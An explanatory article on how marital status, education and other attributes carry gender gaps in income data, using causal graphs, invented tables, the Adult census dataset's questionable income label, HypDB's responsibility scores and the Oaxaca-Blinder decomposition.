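# How education, marital status, rank and years of service carry group gaps in income and salary data

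## How a pay gap can pass through other attributes

A group gap in income data is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, such as men's average wage minus women's, or the share of men above some income threshold minus the share of women. When nothing else is held fixed, it is called the raw gap. The raw gap is hard to interpret because the men and women in a dataset usually also differ in marital status, schooling, occupation, hours and rank, all of which are correlated with income. Economists, and more recently computer scientists who train predictive models on such data, therefore compare men with women who are similar in some of these respects, and most of the gap often disappears. A well-known example is Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people extracted from a 1994 US census survey, in which about 30% of men and 11% of women have an income above $50,000.

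Suppose women earn less on average in some table, but the gap nearly vanishes among people with the same marital status and education. An analyst can't conclude from this that marriage and schooling affect pay and gender does not. Gender may affect pay by influencing who marries and who studies what. Comparing married people only with other married people may also have hidden a real gap. Which explanation is right depends on which attributes influence which others, and a table of averages doesn't show that.

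### Causal graphs and the roles an attribute can play

Analysts write down their assumptions about influence in a causal graph. Each attribute is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct influence. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, give a graph for the Adult dataset with points for gender, marital status, education, working life (type of employer, occupation, weekly hours), age with nationality, and income. Several paths lead from gender to income through the other points, and one arrow runs directly from gender to income. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* stresses that such a graph describes a specific place and time and rests on prior knowledge of it. A graph of marriage and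 pay in the United States in 1994 may be wrong for another country, or for the United States today.

A mediator is an attribute that gender influences and that in turn influences income. If the women in some generation had less schooling than the men because they were women, and schooling raises pay, then schooling is a mediator and part of the pay gap passes through it. A confounder influences two other attributes and so makes them correlate. Age, for example, is a confounder of marriage and pay. People of fifty are more often married than people of twenty and are further along in their careers, so marriage and pay would correlate even if neither affected the other. Estimating the effect of marriage on pay therefore requires comparing people of the same age.

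With a collider, the arrows point the other way, from two attributes into a third. If salary and family money are unrelated, but either is enough to buy a house in an expensive district, the two become related among owners of such houses, because an owner with a low salary almost certainly had family money. Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018), in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, show the effect in simulated health records with a known causal graph. Anxiety and peer pressure both influence smoking, and although they are unrelated overall, they are clearly related among people with the same smoking status. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, ignoring a confounder or holding a collider fixed can bias a comparison.

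Analysts can easily hold a collider fixed by accident. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out that selecting a sample does this if the variables under study influence who is included. A table of full-time wages is such a sample, because it includes only full-time workers, and gender and earning power both affect who works full time. *Quantile Selection in the Gender Pay Gap* (2025) estimates how much this matters. It finds that women in full-time work have higher earning power than women at large, especially at low and middle wages. Correcting for this raises the median gap from 3.6% to 10.7% among people with little education and lowers it by two percentage points, to 21%, among the highly educated.

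The last role is the proxy, an attribute that carries information about gender, wherever it stands in the graph. First names in a payroll file are proxies because they reveal nearly everyone's gender. Writers define the word differently. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, require a proxy to lie downstream of the sensitive attribute, meaning the group attribute whose influence is in question. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, treats statistical association as the central element and gives a good counterexample to the narrower view. An employer who wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness predicts low costs because good health causes both, even though neither causes the other.

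A proxy in the statistical sense need not be a mediator, and the two call for different treatment. Comparing people with equal schooling shows what gap remains when that route is closed. Comparing people with the same first name isn't useful, because hardly any name is shared by men and women. An analyst who reports that names "explain" the gap has in effect held gender itself fixed. Names do cause trouble in prediction, because a model trained without the gender column can infer gender from them. This is why, as Tschantz notes, researchers have little faith in simply deleting the column. Some attributes are both proxies and mediators. In a hiring example in the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), education and hobby both lie between gender and the decision, but the survey counts the route through education as fair and the route through hobby as discriminatory.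 Since both have the same position in the causal diagram, the distinction rests on a judgement about which attributes are admissible as carriers of a gap.

### Interventions, effects and conditional independence

How much of a pay gap passes through marriage depends on what would happen if marital status changed, but a table records only what did happen. The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes the two. P(high income | married) is the share of high incomes among people who happen to be married. P(high income | do(married)) is the share there would be if an outside intervention made everybody married, whatever would otherwise have determined their marital status. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that this intervention removes every arrow into marital status from the graph and fixes marital status at a constant value, while the rest of the graph works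 as before.

Sometimes ordinary frequencies are enough to compute the second quantity. Write M for marital status, Y for income, and Z for a set of attributes that accounts for all the confounding between them. Then

P(Y = y | do(M = m)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | M = m, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The analyst groups people with the same value of Z, finds the share of high incomes among those with M = m in each group, and averages these shares, weighting each by its group's size in the whole population. A plain average over married people would instead weight each group by its size among the married, which introduces confounding.

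The formula needs the graph because the graph determines which attributes belong in Z. Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Suppose someone flips one coin, sets a second to match it, and sets a third to match the second. Forcing the second coin to heads makes the third heads too. If the copying instead starts with the third coin and runs in the opposite direction, the records look the same, with three matching coins every time, but forcing the second coin no longer affects the third.

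The total effect of gender on income is the difference between two interventions, one that sets gender to "woman" and one that sets it to "man", with everything downstream free to respond. Nothing else in an income table influences a person's gender, so in a sample without selection problems the total effect equals the raw gap. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, divides it further, and takes the idea of a direct effect from discrimination law, where a court asks whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of the other sex and everything else the same. In a hiring case, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect leaves the employers alone and gives the men the women's qualifications. Where nothing confounds gender, the mediator M and income, the two are

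direct = Σ_m [P(high | woman, m) − P(high | man, m)] × P(m | man)

indirect = Σ_m P(high | man, m) × [P(m | woman) − P(m | man)]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but they may not if, say, marriage goes with a larger rise in income for men than for women.

A "direct" effect is one that passes through no measured mediator, so if a table has no column for occupation, whatever passes through occupation counts as direct. An intervention on gender is also odd to imagine. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) makes it concrete by changing what a hiring committee believes about an applicant's sex. The committee receives either no information or a false, fixed or random entry. For similar reasons, Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies such as a name. Both approaches change how others treat a person, but not the person's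 earlier upbringing and schooling.

Conditional independence links graphs to data. Two attributes are conditionally independent given a third if they are unrelated among records with the same value for the third. If gender affects income only through marital status, then gender and income are unrelated among married people and among unmarried people. An analyst can test this in a table without intervening on anybody.

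### An invented table

In an invented dataset of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 600 of the men and 160 of the women are married. A yes-or-no column records whether each person has a high income. Among both men and women, 45% of married people and 5% of unmarried people have a high income.

| Group | People | With high income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| Unmarried men | 400 | 20 | 5% |
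| **All men** | **1,000** | **290** | **29.0%** |
| Married women | 160 | 72 | 45% |
| Unmarried women | 840 | 42 | 5% |
| **All women** | **1,000** | **114** | **11.4%** |

The raw gap is 17.6 percentage points. Within each marital status it is zero, so income and gender are conditionally independent given marital status. The gap is the product of two differences:

(0.60 − 0.16) × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.176

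The gap has two factors, the difference in marriage rates between men and women and the difference in high-income rates between married and unmarried people. If either were zero, there would be no gap.

### Different causal stories for the same numbers

In one causal model, gender influences who is married, marriage raises income, and there are no other causal links. Pearl's formulas then apply. The direct effect is zero because both brackets in its sum are zero. The indirect effect is 0.45 × (0.16 − 0.60) + 0.05 × (0.84 − 0.40) = −0.176. It is negative because it measures the change from man to woman. The whole gap therefore passes through marriage. If women married at the men's rate, 29.0% of them would have high incomes and the gap would close.

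The same table could also arise if high earners marry more and marriage has no effect on pay. Suppose 290 of the men and 114 of the women first reach high incomes. Afterwards, 270 of those 290 men marry (93.1%), against 330 of the other 710 (46.5%). Among the women, 72 of the 114 high earners marry (63.2%), against 88 of the other 886 (9.9%). These rates reproduce the table exactly, but the entire 17.6-point gap is now a direct effect of gender, and if more women married, their share of high incomes would stay at 11.4%. Marital status is a collider here, because gender and income both influence it. The gap vanishes among the married because the few women who marry are disproportionately high earners.

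*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. By that definition, there is no gender bias in pay if the first story is true, but there could be as much as 17.6 points of it if the second is.

Pay and marital status may also share causes that the table does not record, such as health or family background. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, consider this plausible for wages in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey. The economists Blau and Kahn had estimated the gender wage gap in six waves of the survey between 1981 and 2011, using 50 control variables and deliberately leaving out marital status. When Hünermund and colleagues included it, using an automated method to select controls, the gap was on average 10.6% larger than in their benchmark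 regression without it. They attribute this to marital status being both a mediator and a collider, with unobserved factors affecting wages and marriage in opposite directions. The larger gap alone does not prove this, since an ordinary mediator that happened to favour women would also produce it. But their simulations show that when a mediator shares a hidden cause with the outcome, analysts cannot recover the direct effect whether they hold the mediator fixed or leave it out.

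Another possibility is that the income column records a couple's income. Each spouse then has the same figure, and a wife with no earnings of her own counts as a high earner if her husband's salary is large enough. Married men and married women would then have nearly equal rates of high earners, and both are at 45%. The arrows still run from gender to marital status to the income column, as in the first story, but the column no longer measures individual pay. More weddings would raise the recorded figures without changing anybody's wage, and the table couldn't show whether employers pay women less. Salimi and colleagues raised this possibility about Adult in their 2018 paper, after their software had identified marital status as the attribute behind most of the gap.

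The data alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct, though tests of conditional independence help a little. According to the same 2018 paper, three graphs produce the pattern in the invented table: a chain from gender through marital status to income, the same chain reversed, and a fork in which marital status influences both gender and income. The last two are absurd because marital status would have to influence gender. That leaves the first chain, but ruling out the others requires knowledge that is not in the data. The explanation in which high earners marry more fits only by coincidence, since its four marriage rates have to be exactly right for the gap to cancel. Many methods assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

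That supports the first explanation, but I think it is weak grounds for judging anyone's pay practices.

The argument depends on exact equality, which an invented table can have but a sample of real people almost never does. If 43% of married women had high incomes instead of 45%, the second story would not require a coincidence. The argument also assumes that there are no hidden causes, and it cannot test the possibility that the recorded income is a couple's, because that explanation has the same arrows as the chain. These questions need evidence from outside the table. Pay records from before and after people's weddings would help show whether marriage raises pay or follows it. The wording of the survey question may be enough to show whether the income is a couple's.

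## Checking what the income column and the sample measure

The income column in Adult almost certainly comes from simulated tax returns, and no survey question asked for it directly. The US Census Bureau asked people about their wages, interest and other receipts, then used the answers to work out what each family's tax return would look like. Most American married couples file jointly, so for a married person the column gives the couple's income, although the usual descriptions of the dataset present it as the person's own.

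### Where Adult comes from

Barry Becker and Ron Kohavi, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, released Adult in 1996 through a public collection of machine learning datasets at the University of California, Irvine. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), Becker took the data from "the 1994 Census database" and kept only records that met four conditions:

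- the person was older than 16 (AAGE > 16);
- adjusted gross income was above $100 (AGI > 100);
- the survey weight, meaning the number of people in the population whom the record represents, was above 1 (AFNLWGT > 1);
- the person worked more than zero hours a week (HRSWK > 0).

Adjusted gross income is a line on the American tax return. It is income from all taxable sources minus a few items, such as contributions to a retirement account.

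Each record has fourteen attributes: age, type of employer, survey weight, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and native country. A fifteenth column, the label, shows whether income exceeds $50,000. *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the original notes, gives the share above that line as 23.93%. Becker and Kohavi wanted to compare classifiers. They listed error rates for sixteen algorithms and described the data as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records."

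Fairness researchers adopted Adult partly because it has columns for sex and race. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces this use to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues and counts more than 300 fairness papers that rely on the dataset. Two standard software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include it as an example.

The original notes don't name the survey, so Ding and colleagues had to identify it as the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and in particular its yearly supplement on income. They then matched Adult's columns one at a time, searching more than 400 survey variables for candidates and translating the survey's codes into Adult's. They accepted a candidate only if every Adult record had a counterpart in the survey that agreed on that column and on all the columns already matched. Thirteen of the fifteen columns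 passed. Native country came very close, and the weight column had no exact counterpart. After applying Becker's conditions as far as possible, they had 49,531 records, slightly more than Adult has, probably because they could not apply the condition on the weight.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996*, income refers to the preceding year and demographic details refer to the time of the interview. That documentation is for the survey two years after the one Adult uses, but if the 1994 survey worked the same way, Adult pairs marital status in March 1994 with income from 1993. Someone who married in January 1994 would be recorded as married, with income from a year when they were single.

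### Whose income the label records

Salimi and colleagues suspected that the income column reports a couple's income because they took it to be adjusted gross income, which depends on whether spouses file jointly. They concluded that the dataset is inconsistent and that nobody should use it to investigate gender discrimination. Other descriptions suggest that the column reports one person's income. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the task is to predict the "annual income of an individual". The original notes use the word "salary", and Ding and colleagues also refer to individual income.

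Ding and colleagues could have settled what the income label measures, since it is among the thirteen columns they matched exactly. But their appendix names survey variables only for the two problem columns, native country and weight, so their phrase "individual income" describes the label without establishing which variable it came from.

Better evidence comes from Census-Income, a larger file that Kohavi and Terran Lane later prepared from the 1994 and 1995 surveys. In their notes, which OpenML's *Census-Income* reproduces, they say they took its label from the "total person income" field "rather than the 'adjusted gross income'", and warn that it may therefore behave differently from Adult's. Kohavi worked on both files, so this is close to first-hand evidence that Adult's label is adjusted gross income.

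The counts agree with him.

| | Adult | Census-Income |
|---|---|---|
| Survey years | 1994 | 1994 and 1995 |
| People | 48,842 | 299,285 |
| Income behind the label | adjusted gross income | total personal income |
| People above $50,000 | about 11,700 | 18,568 (about 9,300 a year) |
| Women's share of the file | 33% | 52% |

Becker's four conditions can only remove people, so if the two labels measured the same thing, Adult should have fewer high-income people than a typical year of Census-Income, which even includes children. Instead, it has about a quarter more. For Adult's label to be personal income, the 1994 survey would have to supply 63% of the high incomes in Census-Income, which pools two similar years. Adjusted gross income includes some capital gains that the Bureau imputed, and these may lift a few people over the line, but hardly enough to explain the excess. Adding wives'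 wages to their husbands' could easily explain it.

In this survey, a married person's adjusted gross income is the couple's combined figure because of how the Census Bureau calculated it. According to IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes the survey's files to researchers, interviewers never asked for adjusted gross income. The Bureau's tax model produced it by simulating returns. Lin (2022), in *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model*, describes the version that the Bureau ran from the early 1980s until 2004, a period that includes the Adult data. The Bureau formed filing units, each consisting of an individual or a married couple with any dependants, and gave married people joint filing status. It then added up each unit's reported income and imputed capital gains. Treating couples as joint filers simplifies reality only a little, since the vast majority have filed jointly since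 1948, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *It's Time to End Joint Tax Filing* (2025).

Salimi and colleagues were therefore right in substance, though not in every detail. They wrote that the figure comes from the individual's tax forms, but it comes from a simulation. It also covers a filing unit, which may be smaller than a household. For example, a grown son with a good job files his own return even if he lives with his parents.

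The label records individual income for single people but the couple's combined income for married people, while the columns for hours, occupation and schooling describe only one spouse. A nurse on $30,000 who is married to a teacher on $25,000 therefore counts as a high earner in Adult, but a nurse on $45,000 who lives alone does not.

### The missing wives

Salimi and colleagues also noticed that Adult has more married men than married women. The relationship column in the public file lists 19,716 husbands and 2,331 wives. This gap accounts for the whole shortage of women in the dataset, because among people who are neither husbands nor wives, women outnumber men by about 13,900 to 12,900.

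The Census Bureau surveys whole households, so the original data must have included most of these husbands' wives, and Becker's conditions must have removed them. The condition on hours explains why wives without jobs are missing. But most married women in the United States were in paid work by 1994, so that condition alone would have left thousands more than 2,331 wives.

The requirement that adjusted gross income exceed $100 is a more likely cause. The Bureau may have entered a couple's income on one spouse's record, usually the husband's, and zero on the other's. The requirement would then remove the second spouse from the sample, no matter how much she earned. This is a hypothesis, because the documentation does not specify what the 1994 file contains for the second spouse.

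*UH_AGI_A1*, the IPUMS CPS entry for adjusted gross income in the 1992 to 2010 surveys, includes the note "value is from tax filing unit head". The 1996 documentation uses a code of zero for people with no adjusted gross income. Lin explains that in the current tax model, the Census Bureau merges each couple's results back onto the main filer's record.

In Census-Income, about 119,000 people have joint filing status, nearly as many as the 126,000 who live with a civilian spouse. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because the Bureau must have entered filing status on both spouses' records and could have copied the income to both as well. If it had, though, most working wives would have passed Becker's conditions and Adult would contain many thousands of them, so the count of wives in Adult favours the hypothesis. Anyone with the 1994 survey file could settle the question by checking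 whether the wives of joint filers have an adjusted gross income of zero.

In Adult's training set, 45% of husbands and 48% of the few remaining wives are recorded as above $50,000. These similar shares would fit the column measuring a couple's income, although wives who remain after such a filter may be unusual in other ways.

### How a filter can produce the whole gap

Dropping people with no recorded income can create a gender gap, and make marital status appear to carry it, even when men and women earn the same. An invented population has 1,000 married couples, 400 single men and 400 single women. Everyone works, and pay does not differ by sex. Among single people, 10% have an income above $50,000, and 45% of couples have a combined income above that amount. The survey agency records the couple's income under the husband in 900 cases and under the wife in 100. An analyst then drops everyone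 with no recorded income.

| Group left in the file | People | Above $50,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 900 | 405 | 45% |
| Single men | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| **All men** | **1,300** | **445** | **34.2%** |
| Married women | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Single women | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| **All women** | **500** | **85** | **17.0%** |

In the population, there is no gap between men and women, and they are equally likely to be married. The filter deleted 900 wives and only 100 husbands, so the file shows different marriage rates for men and women and a raw gap of 17.2 percentage points. That gap disappears among people with the same marital status, so someone who relied on the file would wrongly conclude that marriage carries all of it. Presence in the file is a collider here, as it is in a table of full-time wages.

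Real differences in pay and working lives surely also contribute to the gap in Adult, but the file lacks the information needed to separate their effect from that of the filter. This weakens any ranking of attributes computed from Adult, including the one from Salimi and colleagues' software, which put marital status first.

### Where the income threshold falls

The label also depends on the choice of $50,000 as the threshold. Ding and colleagues report that this was the 76th percentile of income in 1994, when the median was $26,000, and the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. These percentiles match the shares in Adult, where 76% of people and 89% of women are at or below the threshold, so they seem to describe Adult's sample and label more than Americans' individual incomes. The threshold is even more extreme for women when measured by personal income, with 97.5%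 of women and girls in Census-Income below it.

So few women in Adult are above the income threshold that a model can look accurate on women without having learned much. Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on Adult that predicted 85% of all labels correctly, 91.4% among Black people and 92.7% among women. This is unusual, because models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. But guessing that no woman in the file has a high income would be right for about 89% of them.

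To test how much the income threshold matters, Ding and colleagues used the dollar amounts in their reconstruction to vary it from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold, they trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and measured two gaps between groups. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model predicts to be above the threshold. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who really are above it. Both gaps, and the model's accuracy, changed substantially as the threshold moved. Some of this change is arithmetic, since a very low or very high threshold puts nearly everybody on the same side and leaves little room for a difference between groups.

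Ding and colleagues also tried three ways of removing the demographic parity gap: changing the training data, constraining the model during training, and adjusting the finished model's predictions. Closing the gap reduced accuracy considerably more with the income cutoff near $25,000 than near $50,000. When they enforced demographic parity during training, the remaining equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cutoff rose. At the highest cutoffs, so few people earned above the cutoff that the uncertainty in this gap made the methods hard to compare.

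A researcher who tests a fairness repair only at $50,000 may thus report that it barely reduces accuracy, when the same repair would reduce accuracy much more at a threshold close to the median. Joint incomes may add to the problem. A married couple who earn $26,000 each have $52,000 on a joint return. At a threshold of $25,000, either would count as a high earner alone, but at $50,000 they count only if their incomes are combined. Moving the threshold may therefore also change how strongly marital status predicts the label.

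### Replacement data

Ding and colleagues built several new datasets, including ACSIncome, which they designed to replace Adult. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year and is mandatory under federal law. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 people and ten attributes, including sex, race, marital status, education, occupation and weekly hours.

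Its label comes from a field called "Total person's income", so a married person's label reflects only that person's income. The filter, which also uses this field, keeps people over 16 who have a personal income above $100 and usually work at least one hour a week. A wife with a job stays in the data whether or not she files taxes with her husband. Users can set the income threshold themselves. The default of $50,000 is less extreme than it was in 1994, and about 37% of people are above it.

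ACSIncome still leaves out everyone without paid work, so it has the same selection problem as any table of workers. Total personal income also includes money that no employer paid. Results depend heavily on the state. Ding and colleagues found that adjusting a model's predictions to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others, and that a model that met the criterion in one state could fail it in another. Results varied less over time. When they trained a model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly and the gap stayed almost constant.

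Ding and colleagues measured the share of high-income people their model correctly identified. In the reconstructed Adult data, it identified 58.0% of high-income White people and 46.5% of high-income Black people, a difference of 11.5 points. In the 2018 data, it identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a difference of 14.8 points. The researchers take this as evidence that neither more data nor the passage of time is enough to reduce disparities. They may well be right, but if the 1994 label combines spouses' incomes and the 2018 label does not, some of the change could come from the definition of income, because Black and White Americans marry at different rates.

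The Fairlearn package now offers the newer dataset too. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* presents it as an improved alternative to Adult and lists its size, more recent date and adjustable threshold among the advantages. For studying men's and women's pay, the personal income field is a bigger advantage than any of these.

Adult is still somewhat useful for testing methods. Ding and colleagues distinguish between using census data to compare algorithms and using it to study inequality, and a repair method can be tested on a column regardless of what the column measures. But Adult is close to useless as evidence about how employers pay women, and Salimi and colleagues' warning deserves more attention than it has had.

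### Checks for any income table

- Find the exact field behind the income column and read its definition, including whether anyone asked the question or a model filled in the answer. Then compare husbands with wives. If they reach high incomes at nearly the same rate while single men and women earn far less, the figure may belong to the couple.
- Get the extraction rule and count men and women, married and single, before and after applying it. A household survey should contain about as many wives as husbands. Conditions on income, hours or tax status are the likeliest to remove one sex more than the other.
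- Work out which percentile the threshold represents in each group, and recompute the gap at several other thresholds, one of them near the median. If the table has only a yes-or-no column, go back to the original survey for the amounts.

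## Measuring how much of the gap passes through each attribute

Several methods from database research, labour economics and causal statistics divide a raw gap among the attributes that may carry it. Their results on the same data can differ by almost the whole gap. A 2026 paper reported two analyses of the Adult dataset. The direct path from gender to income accounted for about 16 of the gap's 19 percentage points in one analysis and almost none in the other, mainly because the two analyses made different assumptions about which attributes cause which.

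### From a query to a ranking in HypDB

HypDB identified marital status as the attribute behind most of Adult's gap. Salimi and colleagues built the software for people who query databases and interpret the results as causal effects. The usual query groups records by one attribute and averages another. For Adult, the query groups people by gender and averages a column that is 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 for the rest.

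Such averages can rank groups in the wrong order. In flight records from four airports, American Airlines has fewer delays than United overall but more delays at each airport, because American flies more from the airports where delays are rare. HypDB therefore searches for two sets of attributes to hold fixed before it compares the groups: the direct causes of the grouping attribute, which may be confounders, and the other direct causes of the outcome, which may be mediators.

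HypDB has no causal graph to start from, so it infers these causes from the table. It first drops columns that duplicate another column, as Adult's two education columns do, and columns whose values differ in nearly every row, such as ID numbers. It then finds the Markov boundary of the grouping attribute, which is the smallest set of attributes that, once fixed, makes the grouping attribute independent of all the others. This set contains the grouping attribute's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To pick out the causes, HypDB searches for pairs of attributes that have the grouping attribute as a collider, or common effect. A second pass removes any candidate that is independent of the grouping attribute once some other attributes are fixed.

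All of this depends on tests of conditional independence. HypDB measures association with conditional mutual information, written I(T;Y|Z), which is zero when T and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Estimates from a finite sample are almost never exactly zero, so HypDB shuffles the values of T many times within each group defined by Z and counts how often the shuffled data show an association as strong as the real one. Shuffling a whole database is slow, so HypDB instead draws random tables of counts with the same row and column totals, which has the same effect. The search took 65 seconds on Adult, longer than on any of the four other real or simulated datasets in the same experiment.

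If the men and women in the table have the same mix of the chosen attributes, the original query can stand. Otherwise HypDB rewrites it. The new query sorts people into blocks that agree on all the chosen attributes and applies the adjustment formula to women and men, with Z for the confounders:

total effect = Σ_z [E(Y | woman, z) − E(Y | man, z)] × P(z)

Here E(Y | …) is the average outcome, which is a share when the column is yes-or-no. For the direct effect, HypDB uses Pearl's formula, so rows in the same block must also have the same mediator values, and the weights are based on the distribution of mediators in one of the two groups. Blocks that contain only men or only women can't be used to compare the two, so the query discards them and computes the weights from the rest.

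| Adult, share above $50,000 | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 11% | 30% | 19 points |
| Rewritten for the total effect | 23% | 25% | under 2 points |
| Rewritten for the direct effect | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

The published figure gives the raw difference as 0.29, apparently a mistake for 0.19. The remaining 1-point difference is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of women with high incomes barely changes between the first and last rows, while the share of men falls from 30% to 11%. One would expect this if the weights follow the women's mix of marital status, schooling and jobs. Men with that mix would reach high incomes about as rarely as the women do.

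The middle row isn't an estimate of the total effect of gender. Gender has no confounders in an income table, so its total effect should equal the raw gap of 19 points. The row shows less than 2 points, which means HypDB adjusted for attributes that gender influences. HypDB's search assumes that the grouping attribute has at least two unconnected causes in the table, but gender has none. In one of the cases where that assumption fails, it falls back on the entire Markov boundary except the outcome. For gender, that boundary would include its effects, which may explain the low figure.

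HypDB does better where the structure is simpler. In simulated health records, where lung cancer has no direct effect on car accidents, it cut a raw difference of 17 points to 0.4. In the 1973 admissions records of the University of California, Berkeley, 46% of men and 30% of women were admitted, but with department held fixed, the rates were 27% for men and 32% for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

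### What a responsibility score of 0.58 means

HypDB also ranks the attributes by "responsibility" for the bias in the query. On Adult, marital status scores 0.58, education 0.13, capital gains 0.07, and weekly hours and age 0.04 each. The lower-ranked attributes share the remaining 0.14. It is tempting to conclude that marriage carries 58% of the pay gap, but the definition doesn't allow it. For an attribute Z in the set V of chosen attributes, with T for gender, the score is

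ρ(Z) = [I(T;V) − I(T;V | Z)] / Σ_{W in V} [I(T;V) − I(T;V | W)]

The numerator is the drop in the association between gender and the whole set once Z is fixed. In a footnote, Salimi and colleagues expand this difference into entropies, and everything cancels except the mutual information between gender and Z alone. The score is therefore

ρ(Z) = I(T;Z) / Σ_{W in V} I(T;W)

Income does not appear in it. A score of 0.58 means that marital status accounts for 58% of the summed associations between gender and the chosen attributes. It measures how differently men and women are distributed over marital status, relative to the other columns, and says nothing about how much marital status matters for pay. **It is not a share of the pay gap.**

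In the invented table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, marriage carries the whole 17.6-point gap. We could add a height column in which 900 of the men and 100 of the women are taller than 170 cm, and let height affect income just enough for the software to select it. Height would have 0.531 bits of mutual information with gender, compared with 0.155 for marital status. Height would then score 0.77 and marital status 0.23, although height would carry almost none of the gap. Similarly, weekly hours could matter a good deal on Adult despite scoring 0.04.

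Income does enter HypDB's finer explanations, which are combinations of a gender, an attribute value and an outcome. The software ranks the combinations by how much each contributes to the association between gender and the attribute, ranks them again for the association between income and the attribute, and merges the two lists. For marital status on Adult, the top combination is married, male and high income, followed by single, female and low income. These results led the researchers to the surplus of husbands and to their suspicion about household income. The ranking therefore helped identify columns worth inspecting, even though its numbers don't measure anything about pay.

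### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

The share of the pay gap that passes through an attribute depends on both how much men and women differ in that attribute and how much it affects income. Labour economists have calculated such shares since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published the method now named after them. Giesecke and Jann write in *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* that the gap in average wages between American men and women was then about 45%, and that the question was how much of it came from characteristics such as schooling and experience.

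The analyst fits a separate regression for each group. With marital status as the only attribute, these are income = a + b × married, where a is the share of high incomes among unmarried people and b is the extra share among married people. Writing X̄ for the proportion married, the gap splits as follows:

gap = (X̄_men − X̄_women) × b_men + [(a_men − a_women) + X̄_women × (b_men − b_women)]

Economists call the first product the explained part, because it comes from the difference in marriage rates. The bracket is the unexplained part, which comes from income differences between men and women with the same marital status. With several attributes, the explained part is the sum of one product for each attribute.

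In the invented table, a is 0.05 and b is 0.40 for both sexes. The explained part is (0.60 − 0.16) × 0.40 = 0.176 and the unexplained part is zero, so marriage accounts for all of the gap.

If only 25% of married women had high incomes and the other numbers stayed the same, women's overall share would fall to 8.2% and the gap would widen to 20.8 points. The formula above multiplies the difference in marriage rates by the men's coefficient, but an analyst could equally use the women's, which would now be 0.20.

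| Coefficient used for the explained part | Explained | Unexplained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's (0.40) | 17.6 points | 3.2 points | 85% |
| Women's (0.20) | 8.8 points | 12.0 points | 42% |

Both rows are correct. The explained part in the first row is the change in men's share if men married at the women's rate, and the explained part in the second is the change in women's share if women married at the men's rate. Apart from the sign, Pearl's formulas take the indirect effect from the first row and the direct effect from the second. The indirect effect is 17.6 points and the direct effect is 12.0, which add up to 29.6 points, more than the total gap of 20.8.

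The choice of reference group can even change the direction of the result. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) study deaths among intensive-care patients with a raised heart rate, where men's mortality was 3.5 points above women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, they reduced it by 0.7 points, though that figure could be due to chance. Across 139 subsets of the data, ordinary linear regression produced at least one reversal of sign in 27, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two. More flexible models produced more reversals. TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, produced them in 76 subsets, 19 of them significant. Reversals were rare in US labour force data, probably because the group with higher baseline pay often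 also gets more for its experience. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions, which takes almost no extra work.

Some economists avoid the choice by taking the coefficients from a pooled regression on both groups. Jann (2008) points out in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* that if this regression leaves out gender and men have more schooling, the coefficient on schooling absorbs some of the difference between the sexes, and the explained part comes out too large. Including gender in the pooled regression removes the distortion.

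A breakdown of the unexplained part is much less trustworthy than a breakdown of the explained part, because it depends on which category the analyst uses as the baseline. In the altered table, with unmarried people as the baseline, all 3.2 unexplained points come from women's smaller income difference between married and unmarried people, and none from gender as such. With married people as the baseline, the 3.2 points become 20 points from gender as such and minus 16.8 from marital status, even though the data are the same. Claims that a certain part of the unexplained gap comes from "lower returns to marriage" for women therefore mostly reflect the choice of baseline.

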